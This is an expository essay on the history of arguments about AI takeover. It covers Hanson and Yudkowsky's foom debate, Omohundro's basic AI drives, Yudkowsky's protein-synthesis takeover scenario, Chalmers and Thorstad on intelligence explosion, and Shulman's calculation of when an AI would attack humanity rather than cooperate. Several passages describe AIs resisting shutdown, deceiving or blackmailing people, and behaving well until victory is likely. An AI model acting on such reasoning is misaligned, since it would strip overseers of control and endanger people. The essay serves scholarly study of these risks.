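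In this "detour", a general war over resources breaks out. Intelligent agents, unlike plants or animals, can form alliances that include both types, so the less efficient eudaemonic agents would not necessarily die out. If mind-scanning and control over motivation allowed agents to commit themselves permanently and verifiably, some eudaemonic agents could bargain for a place in the coalition that eventually won, and its other members could not betray them afterwards. Bostrom adds that such a coalition would itself be a kind of singleton, and that creating one without the war would be safer and use fewer resources. The detour still weakens one step in his argument, because it shows that less productive agents need not go extinct. This depends on whether permanent commitments are possible, and he only supposes that they might be.

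In *Why might the future be good?*, Paul Christiano (2013) questions the premise that selection favours selfish or joyless agents. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources and resist rivals as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Both would expand first and pursue their real aims later, so selection would not favour one's values over the other's.

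Christiano thinks history looks different for two reasons. First, animals rarely work backwards from distant goals, so only those with a direct drive to expand did so. Second, parents cannot pass on their values accurately, just as a foundation's aims drift towards those of the staff it hires. Machine intelligence might remove both limits. Selection would then favour patience, much as patient investors end up with more of the money.

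Hanson's model fits this reply surprisingly well. Hanson found that colonists in a steady wave are infinitely patient about investments whose returns keep up with the wave. A colonist who planned to race until hopelessly behind, and then build a happy society, would behave at the front exactly like one who only wanted to race. The model ends in ash and charcoal because it assumes that those left behind still want what the leaders want. If some of them planned from the start to stop, more of the commons might end up supporting good lives, although racing would already have used up a lot of it.

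The reply works less well against the outsourcers, whose advantage comes from how their minds are built rather than from what they want. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that agents designed to keep their values might be too inefficient to survive competition, even if they could survive as a singleton. That objection would lead back to Bostrom's argument for a singleton. Christiano conceded that he had not dealt with changes in values during a transition to machine intelligence. He thought people would probably handle the problem, but put his confidence below 90 percent.

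Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, grants that far-sighted altruists may survive but expects them to remain a minority. Corporations and states also plan strategically, and he is unsure how caring about the next million years would help anyone displace them. An egoist who expected to live for billions of years would be as patient as any altruist. Christiano, however, suspects that altruists with 1 percent of the resources would still create most of the value.

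Assadi asks how else humanity might avoid an evolutionary future, meaning one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, and a strong advantage of defence over attack. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without all three, its probability is at least the product of three numbers:

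P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who gives even odds at each of the three steps must accept a chance of at least 12.5 percent. To lower that minimum to 1 percent while keeping even odds on the other two steps, they would have to be 96 percent sure of a world government. Assadi reduces the figure to account for the chance that humanity dies out first. He does not defend any particular estimate, and the calculation does not show whether the resulting future would be bad.

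His example of coordination is the fishing community of Alanya, in Turkey, which in the 1970s limited licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved everyone along one spot each day. The fishers enforced these rules themselves. On the broad reading of Bostrom's definition, a worldwide arrangement of this kind would be a singleton, so this condition is not a fully separate alternative.

Defensive advantage is a real alternative to a singleton, because it could leave many independent powers in place. If nobody can take what a group holds, the group can live as it likes without keeping up with its neighbours. Assadi mentions that the expansion of the universe will isolate groups of galaxies from one another in tens of billions of years. Until then, groups whose values make them less competitive might have to compete hard and put off living as they wanted, and he is unsure they would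 be willing to.

Strong defences would protect what eudaemonic agents already own, but would not stop them from losing the race for unclaimed resources. Assadi's own historical example suggests this. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers could not yet cross the sea to reach them, but farmers took most of the good land on the continents.

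## Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one project could outgrow the world

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared, about whether advanced AI would spread as farming did or stay with whoever built it first. Farmers displaced most of the world's hunter-gatherers, but other villages learned to farm too, so the gains went to farmers in general and no single village ended up ruling everyone else. Bostrom's 2005 note had assumed that a breakthrough in AI could give one agency a decisive lead, and Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether it could. Their posts fill most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a book of some 730 pages. "Foom" is a sound effect for an intelligence explosion.

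Growth is *local* if one project's improvements mostly feed back into that project, so that it pulls away from everybody else, and *global* if they spread through trade, imitation and leaks, so that the whole economy speeds up.

Growth within one project need not be faster than growth across the world. Hanson expected the world economy to grow very fast, but he did not expect one project to own most of it. He saw animal brains, humans, farming and industry as four jumps in the rate of growth, and judged from their spacing that another was perhaps overdue. He thought the economy would then double every week to a month. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

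A lag matters more when growth is faster. If two projects both double in size every month, one that is three months ahead is eight times as large as the other. If they grow 3 percent a year, it is less than 1 percent larger. Hanson's position therefore depends on rivals catching up quickly, and much of his case is about why they would.

On 18 November Hanson listed what he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed on: machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson expected emulated human brains to come first, while Yudkowsky expected AI that programmers write directly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above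 10 percent.

### A mind that works on itself

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the idea that, in the history of life, whatever makes improvements is rarely changed by its own products. Cats evolved by natural selection but did not improve it, and scientists improve science with roughly the brains of the first farmers. He thought that progress sped up after the rare exceptions, such as sex and writing. An AI that could rewrite its own source code could change every part of what was improving it, so each gain in its ability would also make it better at finding the next one.

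In his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky compares this to a bond. If the holder spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, y = m × t. If the holder reinvests it, the total grows in proportion to its size, dy/dt = m × y, which is exponential. He argues that research which already grows exponentially would do something more extreme if the researchers themselves improved. The process would either fizzle, as improvements stopped producing further improvements, or go "foom", his term for explosive growth. A gradual takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

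A reader called Phil asked how Yudkowsky could call a gentle takeoff unlikely while admitting that he could not predict the trajectory in numbers. Yudkowsky replied that the speeds people would call gentle are a narrow range of all possible speeds, much as liveable temperatures are rare in the universe. A further comment pointed out that the AI would not begin at a random speed, because people would at first do all the work of improving it, perhaps for many years. Even afterwards, it would still rely on the human economy for parts. This is a good answer for the early stages. It also bears on locality, since years of improvement at a human pace would give rivals time to notice and copy. A later commenter objected that fizzle or foom was a false choice, because m can take any value in the reinvestment equation and no line separates slow growth from fast.

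Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change in design can have a huge effect was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. They share about 95 percent of their DNA, by his figure, and their brains have broadly the same anatomy, but only humans build cities. Natural selection got from the common ancestor to humans in about five million years, and each further step did not seem to take exponentially longer. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees, or any larger number, cannot do what one person can. He inferred that one large mind might do what no number of cooperating smaller ones could.

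He called this only a light suggestion, because five million years is long enough for many small adaptations to add up. The comparison also supports local growth only if the leading AI differs from its rivals as humans differ from chimpanzees. Chimpanzees could not copy language however long they watched people talk, whereas some hunter-gatherers did copy farming.

Yudkowsky gave other reasons to expect progress in jumps, including a sudden gain in computing power. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned changes. The AI then took over poorly defended computers across the internet and gained 10,000 times as much hardware. Even if that made it only ten times as fast, the changes would take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement would run on the larger machine.

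Yudkowsky also pointed to insight. He expected the real explosion when the AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook, since it could then redesign itself as a researcher would. Phil replied that an AI would presumably reach lesser milestones first, which might give people years or decades of warning. Another commenter, luzr, doubted that understanding the code would be enough. He suspected that the program would be fairly small and that the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned connection strengths, which the AI might understand as poorly as people understand their own neurons. This describes today's neural networks fairly well. As luzr allowed, such an AI could still train a better successor, but the work might look more like ordinary research, which needs experiments and hardware, than like editing a program.

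### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools useful for improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew to one project outgrowing the world was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart never claimed the team might take over the world, but it had a head start of years on the most important technology of the century and was using its own tools to improve them. In the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson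 did not think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea. He thought useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart "flabbergasting". Engelbart's tools helped people work, but they did not improve the brains that designed the next tools. The example is therefore better evidence against a small team with clever software than against a machine that can improve its own thinking. It still leaves Hanson's question of whether such a machine would need thousands of small insights from outside or could produce them all itself.

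He then listed factors that determine how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when early wins help produce later ones. It narrows when competitors need inputs from each other, share standards or learn each other's secrets. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every alternative on Earth. Farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted all the factors on the list but disagreed with Hanson about how much they mattered. He also added others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

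Hanson also thought that a mind's power comes mostly from what it knows, and less from its architecture, the overall design of its thinking. In *I Heart Cyc* he sided with Douglas Lenat, whose team had been entering common-sense facts into a system called Cyc by hand since 1984. Muehlhauser, who once directed Yudkowsky's institute, quotes a later passage in which Hanson adds that architecture had mattered only modestly to performance in sixty years of AI research. If Hanson is right, a brilliant new design would still lack most of the knowledge that makes a mind useful, and its owner would have to buy that knowledge or gather it slowly. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

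Content could also favour a leader, because a machine that reads well could take in most of what other people have written without sharing anything in return. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for knowledge that is unwritten or requires experiments. Luzr similarly wrote that an AI would have to test its hypotheses, and gave the Large Hadron Collider as an example of what testing can require.

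### Treating progress as a total war

In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson warned that people can see any new technology as a contest, and any contest as a total war in which the other side will accept nothing short of complete victory. This belief tends to make itself true, because a group that holds it stops sharing, suppresses dissent at home and races to get the technology first, which gives its rivals good reason to do the same. An AI project that expected the winner to take everything might behave this way even if the gains would otherwise have spread peacefully.

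Yudkowsky replied with *Singletons Rule OK* on 30 November. According to *Seq Rerun Singletons Rule OK*, a later summary, he argued that people could create a singleton that does nothing nasty, and that this might be better than many agents competing for resources, whose only security is constant defence and deterrence.

Hanson and Yudkowsky could both be right. A benevolent singleton might be better than endless competition, but a race to create one might still be disastrous, because every competitor would expect its own to be benevolent. Treating rivals as enemies creates needless danger if growth is global, but if growth is local, a project that trusts its rivals may lose everything to a less scrupulous one. The two also seem to have wanted different things. A commenter on *Singletons Rule OK* thought Hanson cared more about total welfare and Yudkowsky more about average welfare. If so,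 a crowded, competitive future would look better to Hanson than to Yudkowsky even if they agreed on every fact.

### What history could settle

Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against the past. He reasoned that if changes to the process of improvement matter most, human culture should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, but the three increases look about equally large. He argued that writing could not have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. He attributed industry to networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy, and thought that scientific thinking had often appeared before without much effect.

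Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to predict growth rates, because numbers are a poor measure of progress in design. He gave the example of a new kind of wolf that hunts 20 percent better but burns 10 percent more energy, which could spread through the whole species and leave fewer wolves. Hanson answered that he hoped there was some other data if Yudkowsky could not connect his ideas to the historical record. Yudkowsky said he needed less evidence because he was making rougher predictions. The reply protects his theory from Hanson's figures, but it also means the history of growth can do little to support it.

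Hanson's forecast was not easy to refute either. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the next jump would not resemble earlier ones, so a surprise would have been only weak evidence against it. Yudkowsky said he would be "downright indignant" if engineers who thought a million times faster than people made slower progress, but nobody could check in advance whether they would.

More than four years later, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the argument more rigorous in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He identified the central quantity as the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more thinking a mind can do after using its thinking to get more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms. The mind can then use the added capacity in the same way.

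Suppose each unit of improvement leads to k further units. If k is 0.5, one unit eventually becomes two, and if k is 0.9 it becomes ten, after which progress stops. If k is above 1, each round is larger than the last until the mind reaches some physical limit. Yudkowsky had used the same idea in 2008, when he compared an AI to a pile of uranium that becomes critical once it is large enough. The speed also depends on how long each round takes. If k is 1.1 and each round takes a year, progress grows by 10 percent a year, but if each round takes a day, it doubles about every week.

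The value of k also does not determine whether the growth is local. Suppose each unit of improvement leads to 0.6 further units inside the same project and 0.6 among everyone else. For the world as a whole, k is then 1.2, so there is an explosion. A project that cut itself off from the others would have a k of only 0.6, and one unit of improvement would never become more than 2.5. Hanson could accept an intelligence explosion of this kind. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, a later essay, makes the related point that self-improvement leads to a singleton only if it is the fastest way to make progress in AI. A project that improved itself quickly could still fall behind others that pooled their work.

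In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky proposed a way to settle the dispute, though he did not claim to have settled it. Each side would write down its return curves and say which curves past observations already rule out. His examples were human evolution, Moore's law (the steady growth of computing power), and the progress of chess programs. People who study chess for longer seem to improve roughly in proportion, while simple search programs need exponentially more computing for the same gain, so a mind that understands its subject may get better returns than brute force does. Computing power grew exponentially while human engineers thought at a constant speed, so the trend might steepen if the engineers sped up along with the chips.

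Human evolution is harder to interpret. In *New report*, an outline of the paper, Yudkowsky asked how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from individual intelligence and how much from the ability to accumulate knowledge. If most of it comes from individual intelligence, modest changes to the brain brought enormous returns, and something similar might happen with machines. If most of it comes from accumulating knowledge, machines that already learn from human knowledge cannot make that gain again.

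Grace later asked her reading group why people who expect steady growth from invested money should expect an explosion from invested intelligence. One member answered that using intelligence to improve its own design is an entirely new field of investment, and that modern economic growth would look explosive to someone from a premodern society. Hanson, however, expected AI to develop much as investment has. The investor with the highest returns has not ended up owning the world, because good investments run out and other people copy the strategy.

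Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to Dai and Crowley's encyclopedia entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2013) noted that both men acknowledged they might be wrong, and both were wrong on some points. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post, observes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation, although Hanson had expected emulation to come first. Yudkowsky later wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalized earlier and faster than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. Neither development settles whether growth would be concentrated in one project. Paul Christiano took over the case for gradual change in 2018.

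## AI takeover in academic papers, 2008 to 2012

While Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their blog, the case that an AI could take over was also moving into conference proceedings, journals and edited books. The case has four parts: the AI has a motive for seeking power, it can defeat everyone who opposes it, it pulls ahead faster than others can respond, and it gains more by attacking than by cooperating. Most writers of the period worked on one or two of these parts and assumed the others.

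### Motives that follow from almost any goal

Omohundro looked at why an AI might try to take over. In a ten-minute talk at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, he argued that even a chess robot could be dangerous, and he published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever that goal is. Some actions help with almost any goal. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. A better algorithm would improve all its future games, so it has a reason to rewrite its own software. It also has a reason to protect its goal, since it would play less chess if someone reprogrammed it to enjoy checkers as well. Space, time, energy and matter are useful for nearly everything, so it would try to get more of them without caring who it hurt.

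Omohundro (2008) calls these tendencies "drives" in *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the talk. He expects them in sufficiently advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". He concludes that a harmless goal does not make a system harmless, and that designers have to build in safeguards.

He also argues that self-improving systems would behave like the rational agents of economics, which have consistent preferences and maximize their expected value. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles, and other people can profit from it. An AI able to inspect itself would remove such weaknesses before anyone exploited them. Bales reconstructs this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* and concludes that it fails. The travel example suggests one difficulty, since the traveller loses money only if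 somebody keeps selling tickets. An AI that rarely met such offers would have little reason to change. This objection leaves the drives mostly intact, because a robot can work out that it can't play chess while it is off even if its preferences are not perfectly consistent.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with that last piece of logic, although very clever adults kept disputing it. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, objected in a 2018 blog post, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, that an algorithm's goals have meaning only inside the space it searches. A chess program searches only board positions, so its search does not include a person reaching for the plug. This is true of ordinary chess programs, even strong ones. It does not apply to the systems Omohundro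 defined, which choose among actions in the world, so the disagreement is largely about whether engineers will build such systems.

An AI with a reason to want resources does not necessarily have a reason to seize them. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later restatement of his argument, Omohundro lists trade as well as theft and domination among the ways to get resources. He had also suggested in the abstract of his 2009 talk, *Creating a Cooperative Future*, that weaker entities may be able to coexist with stronger ones. His drives would apply to each AI in a large group as much as to a single AI facing humanity. Omohundro's paper is about whether an AI would seek power, which is a separate question from whether it could obtain it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the reasons for each separately.

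### The first AI across a threshold

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a volume that Bostrom co-edited, Yudkowsky tries to show how one AI could take over. He finished a draft in 2006. He starts from the claim that human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so nobody should expect an AI to be kind or cruel in a human way. He adds that people underrate intelligence because they compare clever humans with dull ones, when they should compare humans with other animals. He also argues that an AI with no feelings about people might still have a use for the atoms in their bodies.

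In Yudkowsky's example, an AI learns to predict how proteins fold and designs molecules that will do what it needs. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which make the material and send it in vials by courier. Then it uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone to mix the contents. The resulting proteins form a crude molecular machine that accepts further instructions and builds better machines. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week.

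DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 partly tested the first step in 2020, when it accurately predicted the structures of most proteins. No molecular factories followed, but AlphaFold was a narrow tool that nobody had designed to make plans, so this is little evidence about the later steps. Predicting the shape of a natural protein is also much easier than designing several new ones that work together on the first attempt. An AI that needed ten attempts would have to wait for the couriers ten times, and each order would give someone another chance to notice.

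The chapter is more explicit than the other papers about one AI and the rest of the world. Yudkowsky uses the term "first-mover effect" for a situation in which the future depends mainly on the first mind to cross some threshold. This requires two assumptions. If the first AI across is hostile or indifferent, it can wipe out humanity, and if it is friendly, it can stop later AIs from doing so. He gives three ways in which this might happen:

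- An AI begins to improve itself and becomes superintelligent within weeks. There are so few other projects that none reaches the same point before it can overcome all opposition.
- Two AIs are nearly level. One solves protein folding three days before the other and has working nanotechnology six hours before it, which is long enough to disable its rival's work.
- The first AI to take over the internet's computing power keeps it from all the others, and then slows them down by economic pressure, blackmail or manipulation.

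Yudkowsky points out that a mind running a million times as fast as a human brain would live through a year every 31 seconds, so even a six-hour lead would contain nearly 700 years of thought. The rival would be thinking just as fast, though, so the lead matters only if the winner can do irreversible damage in the physical world before the lead runs out. The three examples therefore require very different leads. Yudkowsky defines each threshold by what an AI could do after crossing it, so an observer cannot tell beforehand how much of a lead would be enough.

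### Chalmers, Good and the speed of improvement

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, Good argued, the machine could design a better one, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, because each machine could design a better one while the improvements kept getting smaller, as they do in Yudkowsky's 2013 model when k is below 1. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the successor designs one 9 percent more intelligent, the next improvement is 8.1 percent, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, but none exceeds about 2.65 times the intelligence of the first. If every step had been 10 percent, the fiftieth successor would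 have been about 117 times as intelligent as the first machine.

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, made the argument more careful. In his paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

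1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban.

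Chalmers supports the first premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a working emulation would be AI. For the second premise he relies on what he calls extendible methods, which are ways of making intelligence that people can easily improve. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level minds but is not extendible, since, he remarks, better sex does not produce smarter babies. A learning program that needs more data or faster hardware probably would be extendible. The third premise rests on his proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever a designer becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. This rules out a series in which each gain in intelligence is smaller than the last.

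In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford, argues that the hypothesis has almost no support. He quotes Chalmers's main evidence, a comparison between Alan Turing and an average human. Chalmers calls the difference between them relatively small, yet Turing helped design the computer and the average human designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that Turing worked when the easy discoveries were still available, so his success cannot show what the hundredth round of improvement would be like. He also argues that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example concerns design skill more than intelligence.

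Thorstad also gives reasons to expect the improvements to shrink:

- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, and in the 2000s fewer than one.
- A single slow component can hold back the whole. If engineers make nine-tenths of an algorithm's work instantaneous, the algorithm still runs only ten times faster.
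- Physical limits are close in some places. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and it is implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

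The evidence about ideas is weaker than it looks. Thorstad cites an economic study which found that chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so keeping up the pace took about eighteen times as much effort. But if chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled only about four times. If effort had grown as fast as chip capacity, as in Yudkowsky's case of engineers who speed up along with their hardware, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

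His case therefore depends on the other points. Extra computing power may make one mind only slightly more intelligent, but it can also run more copies of a mind that is already good at research, and the chess figures do not measure this effect. The slow components are harder to get around, because better programs still have to wait for power stations, mines and factories.

Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Bostrom's 2014 book. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and approaches infinity after eighteen. The model assumes that a system becomes easier to improve in proportion to its intelligence. Bostrom justifies this by supposing that roughly constant effort has doubled machine capacity every eighteen months. But the effort was far from constant, and capacity is a poor measure of intelligence, so this history counts against the model.

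Chalmers claimed less than Bostrom. After 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers (2012), in *The singularity*, still held that superintelligence would arrive within centuries unless specific conditions prevented it, and that people should take the possibility seriously. His schedule allows decades between AI and AI+, enough time for other laboratories to copy the leader. His argument concerns successive generations of machines, which need not belong to one project. He considers four outcomes for humans: extinction, isolation, inferiority, and integration with the machines. Either a single AI with power over everyone or a large population of AIs could bring about any of these.

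Good and Chalmers also compare the machine with individual people. A machine that is better than any single engineer is not necessarily better than all engineers working together, and a takeover would have to defeat humanity as a whole.

### Copies as a source of strength

Two papers from 2012 give reasons to think that a machine could make up that difference. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* groups the advantages of digital minds under four headings. Hardware could let them think faster or do more at once. They could improve themselves by changing their algorithms, adding new mental modules or altering their own motivation. They could cooperate better than people because they could copy themselves, pass skills directly to one another and perhaps trust each other completely. They might also escape human handicaps, such as limited working capacity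 and reasoning that serves social ends.

The ability to be copied would matter most to a digital mind in a contest with the whole world. Raising and training an engineer takes about twenty years, but copying a program that does an engineer's work takes little time if there is a machine to run it on. The paper therefore treats hardware growth and the ease of modifying minds as major influences on how quickly a digital mind could use its advantages.

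Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, developed this point in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then probably follow, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. They describe a "computing overhang", in which hardware keeps getting cheaper while no one can yet write the software for general intelligence. When someone does write it, there is already enough hardware to run a vast number of copies. If each copy needed a $1,000 machine, a company with $100 million could run 100,000 of them at once.

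This route to power does not require machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which weakens one of Thorstad's conclusions. He sees the intelligence explosion as the first premise of the best-known argument for an AI catastrophe. The other premises are that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that most goals give an agent reasons to seek power. Thorstad tries to block the argument by denying that the explosion will happen. His objection works against the version in which one mind becomes vastly more intelligent than people, but less well against a hundred thousand tireless copies of a good engineer, which could be dangerous without an explosion.

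Many copies of a program help with a takeover only if they act together. Like Bostrom's cultures with shared values, identical programs could still come into conflict if each cared mainly about its own survival. Neither paper settles whether people would build programs of that kind. Muehlhauser and Salamon nevertheless expect machines to be able to surpass the abilities of humanity as a whole. A list of advantages makes this plausible but does not show how many copies, or how much extra speed, it would take.

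### When attacking would pay

Shulman doubted that Omohundro's drives would lead every AI to attack. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that might be able to defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to succeed, and for that reason it also has less to gain from trying. What counts is how it values cooperation compared with a successful attack and a failed one. If p is its chance of winning, it should attack when

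p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of losing) > value of cooperating

Suppose an AI wants as many resources as possible and values each additional unit equally. Winning a conflict with people would give it everything, and losing would leave it with nothing. If people let it keep 1 percent of the world's resources, it should attack whenever its chance of winning is above 1 percent. If they offer it 20 percent, it needs a chance above 20 percent. If it thinks there is an even chance that they will break their promise and leave it with nothing, the offer is worth only 10 percent, so it should attack if its chance is above 10 percent. An AI that expects its makers to delete it next month gets nothing from cooperating, so it should attack at almost any odds.

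If the AI wants only enough computing power to finish a modest project, people can easily provide it. Cooperation might then be worth 99 percent as much to the AI as winning, so it should attack only if it is more than 99 percent sure of winning. Shulman therefore suggests that if nobody can make AIs robustly safe, building ones that are easy to satisfy might still reduce the risk. People could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by force.

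In his Memphis talk, Omohundro credits Shulman with a case in which an AI would benefit from altering its own goals. It could deter opponents from harming it by giving itself a desire to retaliate at any cost and letting them see this. An AI could make a peaceful promise credible in the same way. If it rewrote its goals to give weight to human wishes, it would have a reason to keep its word even after it no longer feared anyone, but people would have to be able to check that it had made the change.

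The comparison also has to include waiting. An AI with a 30 percent chance of winning today and a 90 percent chance next year has a good reason to cooperate until then, provided that nobody switches it off or builds a rival first. Its good behaviour this year would be little evidence of how it would behave next year. As the chance of winning approaches certainty, even an AI that is almost satisfied has a reason to attack, because the risk of losing becomes smaller than the remaining risk that people will let it down.

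In the simple version of the calculation, humanity is a single party that can make an offer and keep it. Among rival states and companies, a company can promise an AI only a share of what the company owns, and a government that learned of the bargain might cancel it. Other AIs would also change the odds by siding with the attacker or its victims.

Of the six papers, Shulman's comes closest to specifying how much advantage is enough, and the answer depends on the AI's goals. A 2 percent chance of winning would be enough for the first AI in the example to attack, while 98 percent would not be enough for the one with the modest project. But the calculation takes this probability, p, as an input, and p depends on weapons, police, rival machines and how quickly people notice the danger. It could also be rational for an AI to attack when it would very likely lose, so an advantage large enough to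 justify attacking may be too small to win. The literature had no term for an advantage large enough to win until Bostrom's 2014 book called it a "decisive strategic advantage".

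## Models of a race between AI projects, 2009 to 2013

Shulman treated humanity as a single party when he worked out the odds at which an AI should attack, but his papers on arms races are about rival states. Several writers wanted regulation to slow AI research, to allow time to make the machines safe. Their opponents replied that competition between countries would defeat any such rule, as they thought it had defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) examined how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds, given how much a bomb differs from software that can do the work of skilled people.

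In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong continued this work in an extended abstract for a collection of essays on the singularity. They thought a race for advanced AI might be winner-take-all. If AI made research a hundred times faster, six months of sole access would bring fifty years of progress at the old rate, and a lead that large might let the leader disarm even nuclear-armed rivals. A lead in drones would matter less, since a state that is slightly behind can still use nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

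Leads of that length are common. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. But the technology also spread between countries, because Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, and Britain had taken part in it. Shulman and Armstrong therefore made their conclusion depend on how fast a project grows internally compared with how fast its technology spreads, a question Hanson and Yudkowsky had not settled.

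Nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly when used, whereas AI could cause a catastrophe during development. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere. Their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and a formal study confirmed it only after the tests. Because the risk seemed so small, the episode is weak evidence about whether governments would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a risk to everyone. In an AI race, governments might face that choice repeatedly. For example, more computing power would let a project run faster AIs or more copies of them, but people could no longer supervise their work in detail. The states least worried about the risk would be the most likely to accept it, and so to take the lead.

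Shulman and Armstrong thought that states would gain more from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to agree on and enforce. Building a bomb takes rare materials and large, conspicuous equipment. AI research seemed to need only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines throughout every member state. A state that breaks a nuclear treaty can face sanctions afterwards, but one that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them.

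Inspection may be easier now than it looked in 2011, because a giant data centre is harder to hide than a group of programmers. Superintelligence would require an immense concentration of computing infrastructure, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026).

Shulman and Armstrong also suggested that early AI systems could solve the enforcement problem. If those systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, the powers could impose safety rules on everyone and take the remaining steps slowly. A single power that did this would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense. But it would have to win the race first, which gives every state another reason to hurry.

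### The rules of the race

The 2011 abstract promised a mathematical model of such a race, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, provided one in eight pages. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
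3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
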